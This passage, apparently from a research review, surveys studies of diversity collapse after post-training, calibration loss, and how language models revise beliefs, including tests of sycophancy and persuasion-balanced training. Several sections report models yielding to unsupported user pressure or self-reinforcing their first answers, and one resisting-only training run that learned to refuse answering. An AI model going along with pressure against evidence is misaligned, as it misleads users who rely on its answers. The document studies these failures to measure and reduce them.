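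A study of 17 models seems to go further. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that instruction-tuned systems collapse in entropy and that RLHF makes this no worse. The study did not measure the entropy of answers, however. It counted 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each one's frequency by its frequency in a sample of human-written text. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as people do. Thirteen of the models were released ones, and they included four pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions:

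| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes from the high p-values that alignment training does not increase the distortion, although the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. With only 24 features, a few of which have very large ratios, a test can easily miss a real effect. No pair compares a model after SFT with the same model after RLHF, so the study cannot separate their effects.

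Base models also overuse these features, perhaps partly because the prompts all asked for expository essays. Essays contain more headings and lists than the mixed web text used as the baseline, so even a perfect imitator of human essays would have a ratio above 1. Mahapatra gives this mismatch as part of the explanation.

### Similarity within and between finished models

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts to which people would give many different answers, such as requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models. They also calculated a utility score out of ten, which gives credit only for new answers, weights each by its quality, and assumes that the user has an 80 percent chance of asking for another after each one. Some of the results were:

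| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The researchers wrote eight sets of answers themselves for 100 of the prompts. These answers were more varied than those of most models, even though the researchers all worked or studied at one institution. Within a family, larger models tended to give fewer different answers, but GPT-4o gave slightly more than its smaller version. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of different answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, so much of its variety was of little use.

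Jiang and colleagues asked whether different models' answers also resemble one another. Besides the prompt about time, they used 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in the main analysis. In 79 percent of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

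A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how answers that express different ideas would score. For reference, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the excess similarity is therefore real, but much of the high score comes from answering the same question.

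They also dispute that the metaphors form two clusters, river and weaver. The two-dimensional plot that suggested the clusters leaves out most of the differences between answers. In a pool of 43 models' answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2 percent compared time to a river and only 3.3 percent to weaving, which was not the second most common comparison. Among 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 percent of answers included a river. The correction makes the example more extreme, since one metaphor dominates instead of two. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how uniform the models' metaphors are in general.

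NoveltyBench and *Artificial Hivemind* measure how uniform finished models are. Neither compares models with their own base versions, so they cannot show that post-training caused the uniformity.

### Variety among good answers

A base model's answers vary partly because many are wrong or incoherent. Removing these reduces measured diversity without taking anything useful from the user. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only good answers. They gave versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 from different training stages 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all those inputs.

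By this standard, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models or models trained only with SFT. But their valid programs, considered alone, were more repetitive than the SFT models'. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs in 32 attempts, 8 of them different, and a preference-tuned model writes 28 in 32 attempts, 14 of them different. The second model's valid programs are more repetitive, but the user gets 14 different programs instead of 8. Preference-tuned models also did better on a similar test of creative writing, in which a language model judged quality and similarity.

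The main score also counts two programs as different when only one of them works. If half of a model's programs fail and the other half are all identical, about half of its pairs count as different. The comparison in which preference tuning did worse includes only valid programs, so it doesn't have this problem.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of variety remained when they compared only correct answers. It was 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, and 38 percent and less than 10 percent on two programming tests. So the objection that the lost variety was only wrong answers is nearly right for one programming test but mostly wrong for the instruction test.

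Low variety also limits the benefit of sampling repeatedly. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers added about 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to Think's. But Think was already right 93 percent of the time with a single answer, while the base model reached about 80 percent with the vote.

### Fewer solutions under verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives every correct solution the same reward, yet it can still narrow the range of solutions. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this on five kinds of problem that have several solutions, such as coloring the points of a network so that connected points differ. Their program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, their measure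 is

1 − Σ q_c²,

the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. This is one minus the sample agreement among correct answers, so a model can't raise or lower it just by making fewer mistakes.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on each kind of problem, and the diversity of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with the algorithm that reduced this number most, it did so for 22. The researchers attribute the decline to the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe.

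They also tested seven commercially hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the first three levels of difficulty, these models answered 99.1 percent of the questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions only 23 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 coloring problems eight times each without a mistake, but found an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. In a further test with 512 attempts per problem, it still missed many of the known solutions.

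These figures describe the models only after training, so the controlled runs on Qwen are better evidence of a cause. The figures also don't support the idea that all models give similar answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two independent models together covered more solutions than either did alone, because each had converged on different ones. Models that usually produce the same metaphor for time may still differ in how they usually color a network.

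### Calibration of released models

A model that becomes more accurate should vary less in its answers to factual questions, so lower diversity doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward, and Nakkiran and colleagues later found that models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

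Proskurina and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. The calibration error, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, rose in all nine comparisons. The figures for MMLU, in percent, show how little this had to do with accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
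|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 |

They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number. The error in these numbers fell in six of the nine comparisons, but the tuned Llama model seems to state high confidence whether a test is easy or hard. On ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science, the Llama model was right 82.2 percent of the time before and after tuning. Its average stated confidence rose from 49 to 90 percent, and the error dropped from 33.0 to 8.5 points because 90 is closer to 82 than 49 is. On MMLU, the tuned model was right only 68 percent of the time, but its average stated confidence was 92 percent, and the error grew from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

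Variety of wording was not a reliable sign of any of this. On the common-sense test, Mistral became more certain of its answer while using a larger share of distinct phrases on 62 percent of the questions. Measured by Self-BLEU, however, greater certainty accompanied less varied explanations on 78 percent. The study doesn't separate a model's overall level of confidence from its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much of the damage changing the temperature could repair.

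### Token probabilities as a limit on diversity

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use "calibration" in another sense. They ask whether a model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) allow sampling answers that are both valid and varied. In their tests on 14 models, two problems made this harder.

The first problem is the order in which the model ranks tokens. To test whether each candidate token was valid, the researchers forced the model to continue from it, let the model complete the text with its most probable words, and had another model judge the result. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. Common sampling methods keep only the tokens above some cutoff, so they must either discard valid tokens or let invalid ones in. The losses multiply over a long answer: if a cutoff keeps 80 percent of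 the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11 percent of the valid answers can still appear. Larger models did only modestly better.

The other obstacle is that a few valid tokens have most of the probability and a long tail has the rest. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 98 percent, ten valid alternatives share 1 percent, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the last 1 percent. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the alternatives' share to 2.8 percent and the invalid tokens' share to 88 percent. This matches the 2022 post's results for text-davinci-002, where a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the stock reply and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

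The argument about cutoffs applies to methods that filter a ranked list of tokens, but not to changing the prompt, which changes the list itself. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the spread of answers, as does verbalized sampling. Karouzos and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that collapse cannot be addressed at inference time alone, since the only inference-time change they tried was suppressing the model's reasoning.

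### Why these comparisons cannot isolate a consistency objective

Each stage of post-training changes several things at once, including the examples, the loss, the answer format and the next stage's starting point. Even with Olmo 3, whose developers published the data and intermediate models, Karouzos and colleagues could not vary one factor while holding the others fixed. For most commercial models, outsiders do not know the full training recipe and cannot test the base version.

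Low diversity is also weak evidence that a developer trained a model for consistency. None of the Olmo stages rewarded agreement between samples or compared a model's answers across paraphrases of the same prompt. The largest drop in diversity came from ordinary SFT, which only trains the model to imitate examples. If two teachers wrote those examples in similar ways, a model that imitates them perfectly will be less varied than its base version. A model trained for consistency could have the same low score for a different reason.

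To isolate the effect of consistency training, a developer would have to train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, and add the consistency term to only one. The developer would then have to run the same tests of accuracy, calibration and variety among correct answers on both. If the term merely helped the model learn the right answers, its answers should become less varied mainly where they become more accurate. If its answers to open-ended requests became less varied, or it grew more confident without becoming more accurate, that would suggest that the consistency objective itself was the cause.

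## Tests of how models revise beliefs

A model that gives the same answer every time it is sampled may still revise that answer readily when the evidence changes. Suppose a model answers "no fluid" in all 50 samples for a chest X-ray, then "fluid" in all 50 once the prompt includes a scan that shows fluid. Its answers have zero diversity both times, but it isn't dogmatic. Another model might split its answers evenly both before and after it receives the scan, and so do well on a test of diversity even though the evidence had no effect. To test for dogmatism, researchers have to change the evidence and measure how much the answers change.

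A model's confidence in a belief only partly predicts how stable that belief is. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used classifiers trained on the internal activations of 12 models to estimate the probability each model assigned to a statement. They then paired the statement with others that the model did not reject, and counted how often its probability stayed above a threshold for belief. On average, a belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in this kind of stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83 percent of the combinations of model and subject. Stability isn't good in itself, though, because a false belief can also be stable.

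### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' rule says how far a belief should move:

final odds = first odds × likelihood ratio,

This is why a test result that is four times as likely if a claim is true should raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. One test of a model is the share of this shift that it makes:

share = [ logit(final belief) − logit(first belief) ] / log(likelihood ratio),

where logit(p) is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log odds are convenient because a given piece of evidence should move them by the same amount whatever the first belief was.

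| Final belief, starting from 0.5 | Share of the warranted shift |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 |

A share below 1 is rigidity, and a share above 1 is overreaction. The test says nothing about whether the first belief was justified.

The martingale test relies on the fact that a rational believer cannot predict from its present belief which way it will change its mind on average, so the test doesn't require knowing the likelihood ratio. Suppose the believer gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and is waiting for the result of an experiment that comes out positive 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent if it is false. A positive result has a probability of 0.62 and would raise the belief to about 0.90. A negative result has a probability of 0.38 and would lower it to about 0.37. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by their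 probabilities, is exactly 0.7. If the average were higher, the believer would already have reason to hold a higher belief.

The martingale test compares a model's initial beliefs on many questions with how those beliefs later change. If the model tends to become more confident in claims it first thought likely and less confident in claims it first thought unlikely, it is moving predictably toward what it already believed. The test can miss plain rigidity, because a model that never changes any belief has changes of zero and passes.

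### Evidence for an unfamiliar rule

Models can underreact badly when the evidence points to an explanation they are not already using. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sequences of inputs from 1 to 16, each labeled 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, every input from some number upward is labeled 1. Under an interval rule, the labels return to 0 above an upper limit. Noise flips 8 percent of the labels, so a few unexpected zeros among the highest inputs could be errors, isolated exceptions or the first sign of an interval rule.

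Li and colleagues built pairs of histories in which each threshold rule explains both histories equally well, but a single interval explains all the anomalies in only one of them. They then took an input on which threshold and interval rules disagree, measured how much the model's log odds differed between the two histories, and divided this by the difference for an ideal Bayesian.

After anomalies at three different inputs, fourteen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made only 0.09 to 0.43 of the shift a Bayesian would make. A strong initial preference for threshold rules can't explain this, because even a Bayesian who gave interval rules a starting probability of 0.5 percent would have made more than 0.80 of that shift. Replacing a threshold rule with an interval rule should change predictions only above the interval's upper limit, but the models also changed their predictions well below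 it, as if the threshold had moved.

The models came from three open training pipelines with published checkpoints for each stage. No stage of post-training changed the shape of the response, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did not change any measure of the models' predictions. This is evidence that post-training did not cause this rigidity, although supervised fine-tuning or preference training could still have made it stronger or weaker.

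Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the task and then changed either the data or the objective for another 20,000 steps. One objective rewarded the model with the probability it had placed on the observed label, which favors extreme predictions. This made the log odds eight to ten times as large, but after the researchers corrected for scale, the response to evidence for intervals was the same as before. When they instead removed interval sequences from the data, the model behaved as if the base rate of intervals had fallen from 25 percent to about 1 in 25 million. In this small setting, the data determined how readily the model adopted a new rule, while a reward that sharpened its predictions had no effect on this. A reward for agreement might behave differently, because the reward tested here used the observed labels.

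Models also did not always act on changes in their predictions. In another version of the task, a model could pay to switch to a predictor that included interval rules. At the points where the ideal policy would pay, the models' own predictions had moved toward the interval rule 53 to 65 percent of the time. Yet ten of the 13 models tested never chose to pay, so someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that the evidence had no effect.

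### Whether post-training changes responsiveness

Post-training had a large effect in a test with a simpler kind of information, but it made most models overreact. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt also stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising that share from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the prior odds by 16, so the log odds should rise by 2.77. The base models' log odds rose by only 6 to 51 percent of that amount. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with rises 1.3 to 3.9 times as large as they should have been, while OLMo 3 Think stayed close to its base model.

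Part of this difference comes from scale. The post-trained models gave more extreme log odds in general, so their answers also varied more between texts. Measured in standard deviations of that variation, the stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3, a much smaller gap than in raw log odds. Wording also affected the shift, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in one post-trained model when the prompt named the share of human texts first.

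The change of scale affects whether sharpening makes a model rigid. In the earlier X-ray example, training raised a model's belief in fluid from 60 to 99 percent, and a second test that favored no fluid by four to one lowered it only to 96 percent. That result assumes training added a fixed amount to the log odds. If training instead multiplied all log odds by the same factor, the second test would lower the belief from 99 percent to about 1 in 67,000. Both models are overconfident, but the first barely changes its belief while the second swings from one extreme to the other. Measuring the entropy of their answers before the second test can't distinguish them, because both start at 99 percent.

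*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally went along with claims contradicting what they would otherwise answer at least as often as instruction-tuned models did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since its tuned version agreed 18.1 percent more on average. The rate of agreement alone cannot show whether a model that agrees less has improved by rejecting claims that deserved no weight or become rigid by rejecting good evidence.

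### Overreaction to scientific results

When the prompt states the hypothesis outright, models can react far too strongly to evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built about 96,000 test cases from published biological data for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each case states a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, and provides up to 16 results from related experiments. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true as it sees more results.

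Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a real experiment, so Igoe and colleagues compared the model's updates with the outcomes. Among cases with similar starting beliefs, they measured how much the odds that the hypothesis was true changed with the size of the model's update. A slope of 1 in this relationship means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means overreaction.

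Every model overreacted. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. At that slope, when the model moved from 50 to 90 percent, it should have moved only to 57 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had slopes below 1, and their forecasts were not significantly better than always answering 50 percent.

Reinforcement learning fixed most of this in Qwen3. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The trained model's slope rose to 0.89, and it was the only model whose margin of error included 1.

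The training also made the updates more coherent. A Bayesian who sees a supporting result and a refuting result together should give them the sum of their separate weights. The untrained model's odds differed from what that sum implies by a factor of 5.7, and after reinforcement learning the factor was below 1.3. Igoe and colleagues also trained a version as an ordinary classifier. It had the best overall forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41, and of the three trained versions it gave the most extra weight to evidence that came first. So good forecasts don't guarantee good updating. Reinforcement learning does not have to make a model rigid or incoherent, at least when the reward uses true outcomes and a proper score.

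Instructions alone may not stop the order of evidence from affecting a model's beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge a defendant's guilt from several pieces of evidence. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, but the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The order still affected the models' beliefs when the prompt told them to update as Bayesians.

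The overreaction to biological results seems to conflict with the underreaction in Li and colleagues' task. The difference may arise because the biology prompts name the hypothesis, whereas the sequence task leaves the model to think of an interval rule itself. The models and answer formats also differ, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Irrelevant, conflicting and withdrawn evidence

How a model responds also depends on what kind of evidence it receives. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different supporting passages and asked for an answer and a confidence. On the science questions of SciQ, the results in percent were:

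| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Correct evidence | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant passages lowered it, which is a form of drift because they should have had no effect. Conflicting passages did not reliably lower it. When GPT-3.5 was given wrong reasoning for mathematics problems, its confidence even rose from 74.0 to 93.1 percent, while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 percent.

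Kim and colleagues treat the result for conflicting evidence as a failure to disconfirm. But they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave after reading the passage, which may differ from the answer it would have given before. A model fully persuaded by a false passage will abandon its old answer and be confident in the new one, so high confidence doesn't show that the model kept its first belief. To measure disconfirmation, they would need to track the probability of one fixed answer.

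Models also have trouble when a source withdraws evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) separates cases where the remaining evidence still supports the old answer from cases where it supports a different one. When models answered directly, their accuracy was above 70 percent if the answer should change but at most 45.2 percent if it should stay, whatever instructions they received. A test with only cases where the answer should change would not have revealed this weakness.

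### Reasoning that drifts toward the first belief

Models can also become more committed to an opinion just by reasoning about it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, judged disputed opinions from an online forum and decided whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning from 0 to 1, and its ratings correlated well with those of two people and of other models. The score is M in the regression

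change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

A rational believer would score zero. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for disputed opinions. At a score of 0.1, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by 0.06 in a single step, and it can keep widening over a long chain of reasoning.

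Asking models to think critically made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with none and 0.082 when the prompt told the model to favor its first belief. Debate between two copies of a model did better on forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

A model can get a positive score without biased reasoning. If it starts cautiously, at 60 percent when its knowledge supports 80 and at 40 percent when its knowledge supports 20, its estimates will predictably move away from 50 percent as it reasons and end in the right place. For forecasts, though, the setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the movement was often unjustified. He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but they compared different models and prompts, so some other difference between the setups could explain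 both results. They could not establish the link for paper reviews.

He et al. tested how models respond to their own reasoning, not to new facts from outside. They left a systematic study of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason for future work.

### Rigidity and drift in one model

A single model can hold too firmly to its first answer and also change it too easily when criticized. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice attributed to a fictional second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the second prompt either showed that answer or hid it.

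With a known accuracy, the correct response is easy to calculate. If Gemma is 80 percent sure of an answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, its odds should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. That is a probability of 63 percent, so it should keep its answer. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian value, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
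|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Gemma became much more confident in its answer after seeing it again, even though this gave it no new information. Across all conditions, it changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the prompt showed the first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when it did not. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the first answer with a wrong one in a separate test with easy questions, Gemma rejected it 74.5 percent of the time.

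With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. Gemma switched answers even when the adviser was only 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss. It switched more than half the time when its confidence in the first answer was below 77 percent. Above that level, the rate of switching fell steeply.

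The two errors partly cancel when the prompt shows the first answer and the advice disagrees. Gemma's confidence was then only 9 points too high, so testing only this condition would have made the model look nearly Bayesian. GPT-4o also had both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview was also more likely to keep its first answer when the prompt showed it, but Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its response to criticism in the same way because they could not access its answer probabilities.

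### Models that agree with their own mistakes

A model's tendency to cling to earlier answers matters when developers rely on it to check its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested how often ten models agreed with themselves in two roles, first producing material and then responding to it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers the new question. In others, it writes a flawed explanation or an example of a concept, then judges whether the result fits the request.

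The researchers compared this self-consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.2 in consistency went with about 25 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

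However, this is a comparison of ten models that differ in many other ways. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The association across models also became much weaker without one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then reviews it. A tendency to say yes could also raise some of the consistency scores, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Their results are a good reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of reliability, but don't show that training a model to be more consistent would cause more mistakes.

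### The missing before-and-after comparison

Few studies measure how a model revises its beliefs before and after consistency training. In the sycophancy tests by Irpan and colleagues, users suggested only wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the models would still accept good advice.

Africa and Mani came closer, because their sycophancy test also included problems where the user supplied the right answer. But the problems were to find greatest common divisors, which a competent model can calculate without help. The test recorded only whether the final answer was correct, not how much the user's answer had influenced the model. Dierking and colleagues' before-and-after tests of steerability used instructions rather than evidence.

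The omission matters because resistance to users and openness to evidence appear to be linked. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when a user endorsed it and when a source described as reliable endorsed it. The two rates were correlated across models, which suggests that a method for reducing sycophancy can also make a model less open to evidence. The paper tested system prompts and changes to internal activations, so it is still unknown whether consistency training has the same effect.

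*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores two failures on the same questions: adopting an answer because of unsupported pressure, and keeping an answer when the supplied text supports another. In *Resist and Update* (2026), the same disagreement from a user is sometimes evidence with a stated reliability and sometimes only pressure, and the correct final probability is known exactly. Running either test on a model before and after training with a consistency loss would show whether the loss had reduced drift, increased rigidity or done both.

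## Trials of objectives that penalize both drift and rigidity

Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.5. In one conversation it reads real evidence that should raise this to 0.8, and in another it reads an irrelevant remark that should change nothing. The table compares three invented models under two penalties. The first penalty sums the squared changes in the model's probability. The second sums the squared differences between the model's probability and the warranted one.

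| Model | After the evidence | After the remark | Penalty on change | Penalty on distance from the warranted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rigid | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Drifting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The penalty on change favors the rigid model over the correct one, and a model that never changed its mind would do better still. Developers usually apply such a penalty only to prompts with irrelevant cues, but then the rigid and correct models both score zero, and training has no reason to prefer either. The penalty in the last column ranks the correct model first, but it requires knowing the warranted belief. (The numbers are only an illustration. With somewhat more drift, the rigid model would rank second.)

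An objective therefore needs a standard for what the model should believe or how its answers should vary. Researchers have tried answer keys, Bayesian calculations, the outcomes of events and target distributions.

### Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used answer keys. In their method, persuasion-balanced training, two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn a model writes several replies, some under instructions to persuade and others under instructions to be receptive or resistant, so the discussion branches into a tree. Each reply y gets the score

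s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), summed over the replies y′ that directly follow it,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if not. A bare "I disagree" that leads to two right answers scores 2, so it beats an alternative reply that gives in and leads to none. DPO then trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring reply. In half of the training pairs the better reply resists a wrong argument, and in the other half it accepts a right one.

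The researchers also trained versions on only one half of the data. They tested all of them on discussions in which the model had either given a right answer and met a wrong argument, or the reverse. The table shows how often the final answer was right, in percent:

| Model and training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
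| Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Accepting only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

The smaller model's results are direct evidence that training against drift alone can cause rigidity. After training only to resist challenges, it kept right answers twice as often but accepted corrections only a third as often. The larger model's result is less clear because in some resisting-only runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. Its average accuracy before any challenge fell from 73.1 to 43.9 percent.

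Balanced training also made the larger model less sensitive to things that should not matter. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent without this training but stayed at about 73 percent with it. When an 8B and a 70B model discussed commonsense questions, changing which one spoke first changed their average accuracy by 5.3 points without balanced training of the 70B model and by 0.8 points with it.

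Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96 percent of the 8B balanced model's decisions on whether to switch answers from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. Neither the speaker's apparent confidence nor the correctness of the proposal had a significant effect. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. But a model that decides this way may still reject an answer to which it gives a low probability, even when strong evidence supports that answer.

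A later comparison on medical questions shows how much the balance depends on the training data. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested balanced training alongside DuET-PD, another approach that considers both misleading and corrective persuasion, and their own method, R-FT. R-FT fine-tunes a model on answers by DeepSeek-R1 that keep to a correct diagnosis under pressure. The first column below comes from their main test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which a user applied pressure for three turns without giving new evidence. The other two come from a follow-up that also gave models valid evidence against their wrong answers. All figures are percentages:

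| Method | Keeps a right diagnosis | Accepts a valid correction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2 | 98.0 | 35.7 |
| Balanced training | 61.4 | 78.4 | 68.4 |
| R-FT | 99.8 | 59.7 | 90.0 |

The untrained model kept only 1.6 percent of its right diagnoses, and R-FT removed nearly all of this drift. But the trained model rejected four in ten valid corrections. The combined score partly hides this because about three-quarters of the first answers were right, so keeping right answers counts about three times as much as accepting valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the untrained model accepted corrections, so R-FT may have caused this rigidity or failed to remove it.

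Part of the trade-off may come from how models work. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measures that made a model less likely to adopt a user's answer also made it less likely to adopt an answer from a source described as reliable. The two reductions were correlated at 0.87 in commercial models and 0.90 in open ones. Zeroing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the model's response to corrections from reliable sources.

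*Room to Reconsider* (2026) attributes part of the trade-off to short replies. When models had enough space to finish reasoning, a change in their resistance to pushback no longer came with a change in their acceptance of correction. The result covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also rests on a single challenge that contained no information, so it concerns how models reconsider their answers more than how they respond to evidence.

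Other proposals try to separate pressure from evidence without an answer key. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* requires no training. The model marks which parts of a prompt are pressure and which are evidence, and the method then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which each respondent also predicts the others' answers and scores higher for an answer that proves more common than predicted. Under the paper's assumptions, and with enough responses, an honest answer scores higher on average than one that repeats the user's view. The paper does not prove that training with this reward would reduce sycophancy.

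### Learning from Bayesian recommendations

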